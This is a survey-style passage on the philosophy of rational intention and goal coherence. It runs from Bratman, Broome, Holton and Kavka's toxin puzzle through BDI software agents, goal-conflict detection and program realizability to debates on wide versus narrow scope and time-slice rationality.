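Both of Bratman's forms of consistency concern the intentions a person has at one time. Cohen and Levesque's definition refers to later times, but it does not require anyone to keep a goal. If Nadia gave up her shelf on a whim, that would mean only that the shelf had never been a persistent goal.

Suppose Sartre's student decides to stay with his mother. The next morning he has learned nothing new and still thinks neither option is better, but he sets off to join the fight. That evening he turns back. His intentions are consistent at every moment, and he has good reasons for each. Bratman calls this kind of switching "brute shuffling".

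Bratman rejected the general view that a decision, such as the student's decision to stay, gives a person a new reason to act on it, because people could then create reasons for foolish actions just by deciding on them. John Broome suggests a different kind of requirement in *Rationality Through Reasoning* (2013). A person who intends something must go on intending it unless some event cancels the intention, such as her reconsidering and changing her mind. The student may think again and decide to leave, but his intention to stay may not simply lapse.

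Broome's requirement is easy to meet. If the student reopens the question every morning and chooses again, he meets the requirement, even though he gets no further than someone whose intentions lapse. To criticize him, we would need a rule about when it is reasonable to reconsider.

In *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), Richard Holton describes resolutions as intentions that people form to withstand desires they expect to have later. In one example, Homer resolves to go for a run early in the morning. When the alarm goes off, he is warm and drowsy, and if he thought about it again he would probably conclude that the run was not worth it. Holton argues that it can be rational for Homer to get up without reconsidering. He is not acting against a new judgement that he should stay in bed, because he has not let himself make one. He should reconsider if he wakes with a sprained ankle, but not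 because he is drowsy, since he formed the resolution to overcome drowsiness.

Holton's account suits cases of temptation, in which a person's later judgement is likely to be worse than her earlier one. The student's judgement is no worse in the evening than in the morning, so he has no similar reason to trust his first decision.

In essays collected in *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* (2018), Bratman appeals to the value of governing one's own life. The student governs himself on each occasion, because he acts on plans he endorses at the time. But his plans on different days do not fit together, so he does not govern his life over the whole week. Bratman compares a person's relation to herself at other times with the relation between people who share an intention. If the student aims to govern his life over time, he has a reason to stick to his decision, whichever option he chose. Bratman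 argues that planning agents should have this aim.

Sarah Paul doubts that rationality requires people to stick to their intentions. In *Diachronic Incontinence Is a Problem in Moral Philosophy* (2014), she argues that the value of doing so is a question about how to live. Someone might care more about spontaneity than about long projects without obviously being irrational. Defenders of time-slice rationality go further and deny that any requirement of rationality connects a person's attitudes at different times.

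Paul's view seems right for cases in which shuffling does no harm. Suppose a man with a free summer switches several times between two equally good holidays before booking either. It is hard to find anything wrong with his attitudes. The student's case looks worse because he wastes his days on the road and his mother cannot rely on him. These are good reasons for him to settle down, but they concern the effects of his choices, so they do not show that his attitudes at different times are incoherent.

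### The toxin puzzle

Gregory Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983) separates the reasons for having an intention from the reasons for carrying it out. An eccentric billionaire shows you a toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will detect whether you have the intention, and if you do, the money will be in your account by morning. You do not have to drink the toxin to keep the money. You may not use tricks such as hiring someone to punish you if you fail to drink.

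A million dollars would more than make up for a day's illness, but forming the intention is harder than it seems. Tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking will not change that. You will have no reason to drink and a good reason not to. If you realize this tonight, you will expect not to drink, and you cannot coherently intend to do something you believe you will not do. Kavka concluded that intentions depend on reasons for the intended action, and that a reward for the intention alone does not supply one.

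A requirement to keep one's intentions would solve the problem only if it were very strict. Under Broome's requirement, you could reconsider in the morning, see that you have no reason to drink, and drop the intention. You can foresee this at midnight, so the requirement does not help you form the intention.

You could try to copy Homer and resolve not to reconsider. In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1998), Bratman distinguishes the two cases by how the person will later feel about what she did. If Homer goes for his run, he will be glad he kept to his plan, and if he stays in bed, he will regret it. If you drink the toxin, you will spend a day in pain for nothing and wish you had not drunk it. Bratman counts this expected regret as a reason against sticking to the plan, even though you learned nothing after midnight that you had not foreseen.

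David Gauthier takes the opposite view. Mintoff (2002), in *How can intentions make actions rational*, quotes his principle that it can be rational to commit to an action you expect to be worse, when the time comes, than some alternative, provided you expect to do better by carrying out the commitment than if you had never made it. If you intend to drink the toxin and then drink it, you end up with a million dollars and a day's illness. This is better than having neither, so Gauthier's principle permits you to form the intention and to drink.

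This is close to McClennen's resolute choice, and Gustafsson's objection applies here too, because by the afternoon you already have the money and can no longer choose never to have made the commitment. People who accept his principle may be able to win the money when others cannot. But this shows only that being such a person would be profitable. The billionaire could equally have offered the million to anyone who believed that the moon was made of cheese, and the offer would not have made that belief rational.

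## Goals that software agents can achieve together, from 1990

Bratman held that a person should be able to carry out all her intentions together in a world where her beliefs are true. Around 1990, computer scientists began to build this requirement into software agents, which are programs that choose their own actions to pursue goals. A program needs a definite procedure for testing whether its goals can be achieved together, so designers had to decide which of its attitudes must be consistent and what "able to carry out" means when actions happen at different times.

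### Beliefs, desires and intentions in a program

*BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) describes an air-traffic system that was then on trial at Sydney airport. "BDI" stands for belief, desire and intention. The system needs beliefs because it gets wind readings only from some aircraft at some times. Its desires represent its objectives, such as landing one aircraft at 19:00, landing another at 19:01 and making the fullest use of the runway, and it may not be able to achieve all three. It needs intentions because the wind can change while it is calculating. Reconsidering everything at every change might make it act too late, but if it never reconsidered, it would follow plans that no longer worked.

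Rao and Georgeff's logic represents each possible world as a tree whose branches are the ways events could go from now on. One set of trees represents what the agent believes possible, another what it desires, and a third what it intends. In the basic construction, the intention trees contain only the best courses of action.

The logic requires an agent's intentions to be consistent, and its desires too, although the informal description allows incompatible desires. Further rules connect desires with beliefs. Under *strong realism*, an agent desires to achieve only what it believes to be an option. Under *weak realism*, it must not desire to achieve anything it believes cannot happen. Rao and Georgeff did not think one set of rules suits every agent.

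They took the same view of when an agent should give up an intention. Suppose the system intends to land an aircraft at 19:00, and the wind then makes this impossible. A *blindly committed* agent rejects any change in its beliefs that conflicts with its intention. A *single-minded* agent accepts the change and drops the intention. An *open-minded* agent also drops it if its desires change, for instance because another aircraft has become more urgent.

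Proving theorems in logics of this kind takes so much computation that working systems mostly stored beliefs, desires and intentions as data structures, as Rao (1996) explains. Designers still had to decide whether the stored goals could conflict.

### Allowing inconsistent goals

*Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, by de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues, introduced the programming language GOAL, which lets an agent have goals that are inconsistent with one another. The agent's beliefs must be consistent as a whole, but each goal only has to be free of contradiction in itself and not be something the agent believes it has already achieved.

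An agent can therefore have the goal of being at home and the goal of being at the movies without having the goal of being in both places at once, because the language drops agglomeration for goals. This makes sense because the goals don't specify a time. The agent can go home, delete the goal of being there once it believes it is at home, and then go to the movies.

The method can go wrong when the agent needs two results at the same time. Suppose a robot has two separate goals, to have the front door locked and to be outside. It locks the door and deletes the first goal. Then it unlocks the door to go out, and deletes the second goal. It has achieved both goals, but the door is unlocked. To prevent this, the programmer has to write a single goal that the door is locked *and* the robot is outside.

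### Setting goals aside and reviving them

In *A Logical Framework for Prioritized Goal Change*, Khan and Lespérance (2010) let an agent have conflicting goals but require the goals it pursues to be consistent. The agent ranks its goals and works down the list. It starts with all the futures it considers possible and keeps only those in which it achieves its top goal. It then narrows these to the futures in which it also achieves the next goal. If none would be left, it skips that goal and marks it inactive.

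In their example, an agent wants to always be rich, to get a PhD at some point, and to always be happy, in that order. She knows that getting a PhD is incompatible with always being rich and with always being happy. She then goes bankrupt.

| Goal, by priority | Before the bankruptcy | After the bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Always be rich | Active | Inactive, because it is now impossible |
| 2. Get a PhD | Inactive, because it conflicts with goal 1 | Active |
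| 3. Always be happy | Active | Inactive, because it conflicts with goal 2 |

The agent can take up the PhD because she kept it on her list. But she also stops pursuing happiness, although she has neither achieved it nor found it impossible. Cohen and Levesque's persistent goals do not lapse this way, and Bratman's planners do not reconsider everything when something changes. Khan and Lespérance accept this difference and describe their agent as an idealized one that always pursues the best set of goals.

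The agent would choose being rich even if that ruled out ten other goals that she could have achieved together. The resulting set maximizes her utility only if each goal is worth at least as much as all the lower-ranked ones combined.

Khan and Lespérance wrote in 2010 that, to their knowledge, no agent programming language kept an agent's chosen goals consistent. One language could search for a complete way to carry out a plan before starting it. But it searched for each plan separately, so two plans that were each workable alone could still interfere with each other.

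### Two conferences and one budget

Yoav Shoham proposed in 2009 that a planning program should store its beliefs in one database and its intentions in another, and that the system should keep the two consistent. Each intention pairs an action with a time. An action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can do it, and postconditions, which hold afterwards. Shoham later worked on Timeful, a calendar application that drew on these ideas, which Google bought in 2015.

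An agent that intends an action must believe that the action's postconditions will hold. It need not believe that the preconditions will hold, as long as it does not believe that they will fail. For example, a household robot can intend to cook tonight before it knows whether it will have the ingredients. This requirement is weaker than means-end coherence, since the robot need not yet intend to buy the ingredients.

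Thomas Icard, Eric Pacuit and Shoham suggested in 2010 that a set of intentions is coherent if there is a possible course of events on which the preconditions of every intended action hold. van Zee and Doder (2016), in *AGM-Style Revision of Beliefs and Intentions from a Database Perspective*, show that this is too weak. Their agent intends to attend a workshop at time 0 and a conference at time 1, but it can afford only one of them. Suppose that it has $1,000 and that each event costs $700. It has three possible paths:

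| Path | Time 0 | Time 1 | Money before time 0 | Money before time 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Attend the workshop | Do nothing | $1,000 | $300 |
| B | Do nothing | Attend the conference | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| C | Do nothing | Do nothing | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Each action's precondition is that the agent has $700 at the time of the action. On path B, the agent has enough money at both time 0 and time 1, so both preconditions hold and its intentions pass the test. But it has the money at time 1 only because it didn't go to the workshop.

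In symbols, ◇ means "on some possible path" and pre(*a*)ₜ means that the preconditions of action *a* hold at time *t*. The weak test is:

◇(pre(workshop)₀ ∧ pre(conference)₁)

Van Zee and Doder add preconditions for whole sequences of actions. The precondition of a sequence holds only if the agent can do the first action and, having done it, is still able to do the rest. The repaired test is:

◇pre(workshop, conference)₀

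The agent's intentions fail this test because no single path includes both events. After the workshop, the agent has $300, which is not enough for the conference.

If there is free time between two intended actions, the test has to cover every sequence of actions the agent might take in between. With ten available actions and five free moments, there are 100,000 sequences. Van Zee and Doder acknowledge that the test therefore requires a lot of computation.

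The test also counts immoral actions that an agent could take in its free time. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (van Zee, Doder and colleagues, 2020) describes a household robot, Bobby, that intends to buy food at time 0 and cleaning equipment at time 2 but can't afford both. Its intentions pass the test if it can rob a bank at time 1. If robbery is the only way to buy both, the databases may even imply that Bobby will rob the bank. The test covers only whether Bobby can carry out its intentions together, so passing it does not show that they are normatively compatible.

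### Revising intentions when beliefs change

Suppose the agent starts out believing that it has $1,500, and coherently intends to attend both events for $1,400. It then learns that it has only $1,000. In van Zee and Doder's theory, the agent first revises its beliefs according to the AGM postulates, without considering its intentions. It therefore can't reject the news about its budget just because the news would upset its plans. It then revises its intentions to fit its new beliefs, under these main rules:

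- The remaining intentions must be coherent with the new beliefs.
- If the agent is adopting a new intention that it believes it can carry out, it must keep that one, even if it has to drop all the others.
- It must not add any other intentions.
- It must not drop an intention that it could have kept along with the rest.

The agent must therefore drop either the workshop or the conference, but not both. The rules don't determine which. They also allow it to keep fewer intentions than it could. If one long trip conflicts with two compatible short ones, the agent may keep the long trip alone, because it could not then add either short one. The designer has to supply a way of choosing, as with AGM's ranking of beliefs.

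Dropping one intention can undermine others. When Bobby intends to buy food, it believes that it will have food, so it can plan to cook. Van Zee and colleagues call this a *weak belief* because it depends on the robot's own plans, unlike a *strong belief*, such as the belief that it is possible to buy food. If Bobby learns that it has no money, it must drop its intention to buy food, then its belief that it will have food, and then its intention to cook.

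The intention database doesn't keep intentions that the agent has dropped. If the agent dropped the workshop and a sponsor then offered to pay for it, a program outside the databases would have to propose the workshop again. Khan and Lespérance's agent would still have it on a list of inactive goals.

### Goals that no agent can guarantee

The repaired test checks whether some path contains all the intended actions. This is enough if the agent controls everything that matters, but often the outcome also depends on other people, machines, or the weather.

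Suppose a program controls a light, and its goal is that the light is on at each step exactly when a request will arrive at the next step. Some histories satisfy this goal, such as one where the light is on only at step 1 and the only request arrives at step 2. But the program has to set the light before it knows whether a request is coming. An opponent could make it wrong every time by sending a request after each step when the light was off and none after each step when it was on. Even if each step had an independent 50% chance of a request, the program would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right ten times in a row.

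The goal is therefore satisfiable but not realizable. In *Synthesis of Designs from Property Specifications*, Pnueli (2006) describes a similar system, which must grant something exactly when a request will come later, and says that this "requires clairvoyance". The goal would be realizable if the light had to be on exactly when a request arrived at the *previous* step, because the program could store the last request.

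Computer scientists encountered this problem when they tried to generate programs automatically from descriptions of what the programs should do. According to Pnueli, the methods of the early 1980s treated every satisfiable description as realizable, which is acceptable only if the environment fully cooperates. Pnueli and Rosner (1989), in *On the Synthesis of a Reactive Module*, studied how to construct a program that meets its description for every possible sequence of inputs.

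Abadi, Lamport and Wolper, in *Realizable and Unrealizable Specifications of Reactive Systems*, treat the matter as a game between a system and its environment. The system wins if the resulting history satisfies the description, and the description is realizable if and only if the system has a winning strategy. They also prove that, for descriptions of the usual kinds, if no strategy works against every environment, then some particular environment defeats every strategy, even one designed with full knowledge of that environment. In the case of the light, that environment sends a request exactly when the light was off. Knowing this rule would not help the program, because it would be wrong whatever it did with the light.

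Two goals can each be realizable without being realizable together. In another of Pnueli's examples, a program called an arbiter shares a resource between clients. It can't give the resource to two clients at once, and can't take it back until the client releases it. The arbiter can guarantee to meet the first client's requests by never giving the resource to the second. But it can't guarantee to serve both, because whichever client gets the resource first might keep it forever. The two goals are still jointly satisfiable, since both clients might release the resource promptly.

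The usual repair is to add an assumption about the environment, such as that every client eventually releases the resource. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann, 2008) gives an algorithm for finding such assumptions. The assumption should restrict only the environment and be as weak as possible. If the original goal is φ and the assumption is ψ, the agent's new goal is ψ → φ, meaning that φ holds if ψ does. The arbiter then fulfils its goal even if a client starves, provided another client broke the assumption by never releasing the resource.

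Testing for realizability can be extremely slow. Pnueli reports that in the worst case, the time needed to construct the program is doubly exponential in the description's length, *n*. It grows roughly like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, which is about 4 billion when *n* is 5 and about 18 billion billion when *n* is 6. Some restricted kinds of goals are much easier.

Realizability is a sensible requirement for a controller that must never fail, but it is too strict for coherence in general. A woman can coherently intend to catch the 8:15 train even though she has no strategy that works if the driver calls in sick.

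### Consistency, conflict and coherence in a set of goals

Rosencrantz (2008), a philosopher who studies planning, distinguishes consistency, conflict and coherence among goals in *Properties of Goal Systems*, and argues that whether goals are consistent depends on the alternatives an agent faces. An agent with $1,000 that wants to attend two events has inconsistent goals if its only options are to attend one or neither. If it can also apply for a travel grant that would cover the rest of the cost, the same goals are consistent.

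An agent that doesn't know about the grant has consistent goals in this sense, but its attitudes are still incoherent if it intends to attend both events while believing that it can't afford both.

Rosencrantz treats conflict as a relation between parts of a set of goals, which can show which parts conflict when the whole set is inconsistent. Checking only pairs can miss a conflict, because three goals can conflict even if no two of them do, as Edvardsson Björnberg (2009) points out in *What Relations Can Hold among Goals, and Why Does It Matter?*. For example, someone with $1,000 can afford any two of a $400 couch, a $300 trip and $500 in rent, but not all three.

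Coherence, on both accounts, also involves support. One goal supports another if achieving it makes the other easier to achieve. Edvardsson Björnberg mentions that we could define support using probability, so that one goal supports another if achieving it makes achieving the other more probable. If a woman has a 10 percent chance of getting a job in Paris, and a 30 percent chance if she learns French, her goal of learning French supports that of getting the job. Her goals of learning the piano and repainting her kitchen may be consistent without supporting each other.

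Few conflicts between goals are logical, and Edvardsson Björnberg attributes most of them to circumstances such as scarce resources, laws or traditions. For example, being a cardinal conflicts with being married only because of the Catholic Church's rules. Only some conflicts allow a compromise. A council can divide its money between old people's care and playgrounds, but if it can afford a football field or an ice rink and not both, building half of each is pointless.

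Edvardsson Björnberg argues that goals resemble intentions more than desires, because people adopt them to guide action. Conflicts between goals are therefore a problem for planning, but she denies that having conflicting goals is always irrational. People often can't tell in advance whether two goals will conflict, and new means may later remove the conflict. They could avoid all conflict by setting only vague or trivial goals, but those would hardly guide them. This defence works best for goals that people will refine over time. It doesn't justify an agent's buying a workshop ticket today if the agent knows that doing so will prevent it from attending a conference it also intends to attend.

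### Detecting conflicts over resources

Many conflicts come from a shortage of resources, so a program can catch some of them by adding up the resources that goals need. In the early 2000s, John Thangarajah, Lin Padgham and colleagues developed a method for agents that have several possible plans for each goal. The program calculates the least and the most that each goal could require. It adds up the resources needed for all the necessary steps in a plan, and compares alternative plans.

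Suppose an agent can reach a workshop by train for $200 or by plane for $500, and needs a $300 hotel. The trip will cost between $500 and $800. A conference trip will cost between $300 and $500. Together they will cost between $800 and $1,300, so there are three cases:

- With less than $800, the agent can't achieve both goals, and should give one up before it spends anything.
- With $1,300 or more, it can choose any of the plans.
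- With an amount in between, such as $1,000, it can achieve both only if it chooses its plans carefully. If it flies to the workshop, it will have $200 left and can't afford the conference.

A program that checked only whether the agent could afford each goal would miss the last case. The upper figures are correct only if every plan works. If the agent might pay for a flight that the airline cancels without a refund, and then have to take the train, the most it could spend on the workshop rises to $1,000.

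This method needs a list of what each plan uses, and the other tests need a formal description of actions and their effects. An agent built on a language model often receives its goals as ordinary sentences, so someone would have to supply this information before a program could run the tests.

An agent can reuse some resources, such as a printer or a robot's camera. Goals that require the same camera conflict only if they require it at the same time, and the agent can often avoid this by reordering its tasks. One version of Bobby fails because it can't do this. Its owner has told it to buy ingredients at two o'clock and cook at six. At noon her partner tells it to clean the house, which takes three hours, so it misses the shopping and there is no dinner. If Bobby had cleaned after shopping, it might have done everything.

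Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith (2019), in *A Coupled Operational Semantics for Goals and Commitments*, allow for such delays by letting an agent suspend a goal and reactivate it later. They also discuss two agents that each want the only slice of cake. Each agent's goals are consistent, so checking the agents separately would not reveal the conflict. The conflict appears within one agent's goals only if a third agent, who has the cake, considers promising it to both.

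## What the requirements demand and whether they bind, from 1999

When van Zee and Doder's agent learns that it can't afford both a workshop and a conference, it has to drop one of them, but the rules don't specify which. A person who violates means-end coherence also has more than one way to fix this. Suppose a student intends to finish her degree and believes she won't finish unless she now intends to email her supervisor, but she doesn't intend to email him. She could form the intention, give up on the degree, or stop believing that the email is necessary. In *Normative Requirements* (1999), John Broome argued that rationality forbids this combination but doesn't require any particular one of these changes. His critics think that some ways of removing a clash are irrational. Philosophers also disagree about whether the student has any reason to remove it.

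### The poisoner's plan

*A Problem for the Unity of Normativity* discusses someone who plans to kill his aunt with cyanide. Suppose that Leo intends to kill his aunt and believes that he can do it only by giving her cyanide. We can read the means-end requirement in two ways:

- On the *narrow-scope* reading, if Leo has this intention and this belief, then rationality requires him to intend to give her cyanide.
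- On Broome's *wide-scope* reading, rationality requires the following of Leo: if he has this intention and this belief, he intends to give her cyanide.

Let *E* stand for "Leo intends to kill his aunt", *B* for "Leo believes that cyanide is necessary", *M* for "Leo intends to give her cyanide", and R(…) for "rationality requires that …". The readings differ in how much falls inside the brackets after R:

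Narrow scope: (*E* ∧ *B*) → R(*M*)

Wide scope: R((*E* ∧ *B*) → *M*)

Since *E* and *B* are true of Leo, R(*M*) follows on the narrow reading. It does not follow on the wide reading, because Leo can also make the conditional true by giving up his plan. Many laws have the wide form. For example, the law requires people to hold a licence if they drive, and an unlicensed driver can obey it by not driving.

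If people ought to do whatever rationality requires of them, the narrow reading implies that Leo ought to intend to give his aunt cyanide. He had no reason to do so before he made his plan, and making the plan can't have given him one. Philosophers call this supposed creation of reasons *bootstrapping*, and Bratman rejected it for ordinary decisions too. On the wide reading, Leo ought only to avoid the combination, which he can do by giving up his plan to kill her.

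The example alone does not refute the narrow reading, because one can accept that reading and deny that people always ought to do what rationality requires. The wide reading also has a difficulty. Suppose Leo is so obsessed that he can't give up his plan or his belief about cyanide. He can avoid the combination only by intending to poison his aunt. If he ought to avoid it, and if people have reason to do whatever is necessary for doing what they ought, he has a reason to intend the poisoning after all. A defender of the wide reading has to reject one of these assumptions, or deny that Leo's obsession affects what he has reason to do.

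### Bad ways to remove a clash

In *Why Be Rational?* (2005), Niko Kolodny objects that the wide reading treats bad ways of removing a clash as equal to good ones. Suppose a father believes that his son is innocent of a theft, but also that the evidence does not support this. He could stop believing that his son is innocent, or he could keep that belief and conclude from it that the evidence must be better than he thought. Both changes remove the clash, but the second is wishful thinking.

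Kolodny's test is whether a person can reason from the content of one attitude to a change in the other. The father can reason from the weakness of the evidence to giving up his belief. He can't reason from his son's innocence to the strength of the evidence, since innocent people sometimes have strong evidence against them. Kolodny concludes that rationality specifically requires the father to give up his belief, as the narrow reading implies.

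Defenders of the wide reading reply that a rule can forbid a combination without approving every way of escaping it. An unlicensed driver would stop breaking the licensing law if he drove into a river. We can criticize him on other grounds, and the licensing law is not defective for omitting them. Similarly, the father's second change may break some other rule about how to form beliefs.

### The enkratic requirement

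The dispute over scope also affects the enkratic requirement, which links a person's judgements about what she ought to do to her intentions. Broome states the requirement with two conditions. Rationality requires of a person that she intends to do something if:

- she believes that she herself ought to do it, and
- she believes that she will do it if and only if she intends to.

The first condition includes "herself" because people can fail to recognize that a judgement applies to them. A woman may believe that the winner of a raffle ought to collect the prize by noon without realizing that she is the winner. The second condition excludes cases in which an intention would make no difference. A man with an early flight may believe he ought to be asleep by eleven without intending to be. He isn't irrational, because he knows that intending it won't help.

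Suppose a fanatic has convinced Leo that he ought, all things considered, to kill his aunt. On the narrow reading, rationality requires him to intend to kill her. If people ought to do what rationality requires, his belief would make it true that he ought to intend this. On the wide reading, he can comply by giving up the belief.

Kolodny's complaint has more force in a case from Verdejo's *Coherence Without Rationality, Rationality Without Coherence* (2017). After careful thought, a woman correctly concludes that she ought to ask for a pay rise, but she can't find the courage to form the intention. If she dropped this belief just because she lacked the intention, her attitudes would no longer clash. But this seems irrational, both because she had good reasons for the belief and because lacking the nerve to do something is no basis for concluding that one need not do it.

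In his 2013 book, Broome replies by keeping the wide requirement and adding prohibitions on basing one attitude on another in the wrong way. The woman may give up her belief if she finds a mistake in her reasoning, but not on the basis of lacking the intention. Verdejo answers that the addition concedes the point, because coherence alone is then not enough for structural rationality. Part of this disagreement is about whether to count the prohibitions as coherence requirements. But they do add something, since a list of the woman's attitudes at one moment would not show what she based them on.

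Fogal and Risberg, in *Coherence and Incoherence*, describe the wide reading as dominant and say that the narrow one has largely fallen out of favour. Their own objection to the wide reading is that it cannot distinguish attitudes that support one another from attitudes that are merely unrelated. Consider three sets of beliefs:

- It is raining; if it is raining, the streets are wet; the streets are wet.
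- It is raining; if it is raining, the streets are wet; the streets are not wet.
- It is raining; if you drop an egg, it will break; Washington is the capital of the United States.

A wide requirement forbids the second set and permits the other two, although only the first fits together in an interesting way. The narrow reading explains this difference better, because on that reading someone with the first set has a belief that her other beliefs require. Broome could reply that his requirements concern only conflicts, but he would then need a separate account of how some beliefs support others.

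### Whether there is any reason to be coherent

A set of rules can require definite things even if nobody has reason to follow them. Worsnip cites Victorian etiquette, Mafia morality and French grammar around 1931. People can be right or wrong about what these rules require. But conventions fix all three, and it is less plausible that conventions fix what coherence requires. Philosophers who believe in genuine coherence requirements that provide no reasons therefore have to explain what makes those requirements genuine.

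Kolodny holds a view of this kind. If the father's evidence doesn't support his son's innocence, the father already has a reason to give up his belief in it, and the requirement adds nothing. If the evidence does support it and he has misjudged that evidence, following the narrow requirement means giving up a belief that his evidence supports. Coherence doesn't seem to provide a reason of its own in either case. Kolodny explains the requirement's apparent authority by how things look to the father. The father thinks he has no good reason to believe that his son is innocent, so when we call his belief irrational, we remind him of something he already accepts.

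In *Is rationality normative?*, Broome (2007) is also sceptical, although he disagrees with Kolodny about scope. He finds no satisfactory argument that people always have a reason to do what rationality requires. He rejects the argument that they do because rationality helps them achieve things they ought to achieve. Rationality helps the student who wants her degree, but Leo's aunt is safer if he keeps intending to kill her and never intends the means.

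Broome and Kolodny accept that rationality has requirements but doubt that we have reason to satisfy them. In *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*, a comment on the philosopher Joseph Raz, Broome says the means-end requirement must be a requirement of rationality, since anyone who violates it is irrational. Raz agrees, though he calls the idea of a distinctive instrumental rationality a myth.

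Sceptics may be asking for too much. In *Notes to Structural Rationality*, Kiesewetter and Worsnip (2023) suggest that structural rationality has authority as long as there is always some reason for each response it requires and against each response it prohibits. Those reasons could come from the person's evidence or circumstances.

### The guarantee view

Benjamin Kiesewetter, in *The Normativity of Rationality* (2017), and Errol Lord, in *The Importance of Being Rational* (2018), argue that anyone with incoherent attitudes fails to respond to some decisive reason, that is, a reason strong enough to settle what she ought to do or believe.

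Suppose a tourist believes that a museum is open today and also believes that it is closed. Her evidence can't be sufficient for both beliefs, so whatever it is, she has decisive reason to give up at least one. This explains why we can criticize her without knowing what she has read about the museum, just as people who disagree about taxes can all criticize Ravi.

Fink explains that the view treats the enkratic requirement in the same way. If the woman in Verdejo's example has sufficient evidence that she ought to ask for a pay rise, she has decisive reason to intend to ask. If she lacks that evidence, she has decisive reason not to believe that she ought to. So if she believes she ought to ask but doesn't intend to, she violates a decisive reason in either case.

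This account requires no separate source of reasons to be coherent. It also fits the view that Makinson's author is rational, because her inconsistent beliefs do not guarantee that she has misjudged her evidence.

Means-end coherence is harder to explain this way when the end is optional. Fink describes someone who intends to heal from a deep trauma and intends not to smoke, both of which are permissible intentions. Strange circumstances give him sufficient evidence that he can't heal without smoking, and he believes it. He is incoherent because he doesn't intend what he believes is necessary for his end. But each of his attitudes is permissible, so he violates no decisive reason. If that is right, incoherence does not guarantee the failure that Kiesewetter and Lord describe.

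Kiesewetter and Lord could reply that what the man may intend depends partly on what else he intends. As long as he is set on not smoking, his intention to heal can't succeed, and it may lead him to pay for treatment that he expects to fail. He would then have decisive reason to drop that intention unless he changed his mind about smoking. This reply is convincing when the futile intention has bad effects. If it has none, he has little reason to keep it, but the reply requires that he have decisive reason to drop it. Kiesewetter and Lord would have to add that nobody may keep an intention that has become pointless.

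Fink also argues that the guarantee view is too strict. He says its assumptions imply that people violate a decisive reason whenever they intend something they consider optional. Someone who orders tea while thinking coffee would be just as acceptable would then be irrational.

### Coherence as a separate standard

In *Fitting Things Together* (2021), Worsnip defends structural rationality as a separate standard that can't be reduced to responding to reasons. One argument is that a person's evidence can support incoherent attitudes. Suppose a pharmacist works out a dose correctly from a patient's chart, then reads a credible but false report that a gas leak has affected her ability to do arithmetic. The chart still supports the dose, while the report supports the belief that she has misread the chart. If she followed both, she would believe that the dose was right and also that her evidence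 did not support it.

A defender of the guarantee view can answer that the report also weakens her justification for the dose, so she should suspend judgement until someone checks it. She surely should do this in practice, but the chart and the rules of arithmetic have not changed, so it is not obvious that her evidence about the dose is any weaker. The case for a separate standard depends on whether doubts about one's reasoning count as evidence about its conclusion.

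Worsnip thinks that coherence gives people reasons about how to deliberate. The pharmacist should not treat "the dose is right, but my evidence doesn't support it" as a possible conclusion, and should use her evidence to choose among the coherent alternatives. Leo should likewise rule out planning the murder while refusing the means, but coherence gives him no reason to prefer poisoning his aunt to sparing her, a choice that depends on his moral reasons.

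In *Which Reasons?* (2021), Fogal and Worsnip argue more generally that structural rationality is not responsiveness to reasons of any kind. Reasons can depend on the facts, on a person's evidence or on her attitudes. If a glass contains petrol but looks and smells like gin, the facts give a guest a reason not to drink it, while her evidence gives her a reason to drink it. If she has convinced herself, against her evidence, that it contains water, her attitudes support another response.

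*Structural rationality and the separateness of requirements* proposes instead that coherence may not matter in isolation but may still matter as part of a wider theory of justification or of responding to evidence. A detective gains little by making a set of invented beliefs consistent. But if she bases each of a few beliefs on evidence and then finds that they conflict, she learns that at least one of them is false. This defence seems right, but it does not show that every incoherent person has a reason to change.

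### Requirements on states and on processes

Kolodny distinguishes state requirements, which concern the attitudes a person has together at a given time, from process requirements, which concern how she forms, keeps and gives up attitudes. The father who talks himself into a better opinion of the evidence reaches a coherent state by a faulty process.

Kolodny thinks that the dispute over scope is unproductive if the requirements govern states. On both readings, Leo violates a requirement because he intends the murder, believes that cyanide is necessary and does not intend to use it. A man who has no plans to murder anyone does not violate it on either reading. He satisfies it on the wide reading, because the conditional is true of him, whereas on the narrow reading no requirement applies to him.

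Scope matters more if the requirements govern processes, because they then concern what Leo should do next. Under a narrow-scope requirement, he must form the intention to give his aunt cyanide, whereas a wide-scope requirement also allows him to drop his plan.

A process requirement governs how a person resolves a conflict among her current attitudes. Because changing attitudes takes time, the requirement is diachronic in a limited sense, but it need not require her opinions on Friday to match those she had on Monday. Conditionalization and Broome's rule about the persistence of intentions are stronger, because they make what a person should think or intend now depend on what she thought or intended before.

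### Time-slice rationality

In 2015, Brian Hedden, in *Time-Slice Rationality*, and Sarah Moss, in *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action under Indeterminacy*, argued that all requirements of rationality are fundamentally synchronic. A time slice is a person as she is at one moment. On this view, what it is rational for a person to think at a given moment depends on her mental states at that moment, including her apparent memories. We can still call someone rational over her whole life, but only because she is rational at the moments that make it up.

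An agent's earlier attitudes matter only as evidence and do not commit her to keeping them. Suppose Petra, an art historian, remembers concluding last week that a painting was a forgery. She should give this memory about as much weight as the opinion of an equally skilled colleague who had seen the same evidence.

Hedden argues for this view from puzzles about personal identity. Suppose a machine scans Petra, destroys her body and builds two exact copies of her. Philosophers disagree about whether she survives as one copy, as both or as neither. If rationality required a person to keep her earlier opinions until she learned something new, we would have to know which copy was Petra to know which one the rule applied to. But we can tell without solving that puzzle that the copies should think the same thing about the painting, because they have the same evidence.

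One could object that promises also bind the person who made them, and although it is unclear which copy would have to keep Petra's, nobody gives up on promises for that reason. Hard cases may show only that a rule has unclear limits. A defender of diachronic requirements could also apply them to any later person whose memories and opinions come from Petra in the right way, including both copies.

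Hedden also argues that a person's rationality should depend on what is available from her own point of view, and her past often isn't. In an example Frank Arntzenius published in 2003, guardians toss a fair coin to decide how a traveller will reach Shangri-La. If it lands heads, he will come through the mountains. If it lands tails, he will come by sea, and when he arrives the guardians will replace his memories of the voyage with false memories of mountains. He knows all this. The coin lands heads, and as he walks through the mountains he is certain that it did.

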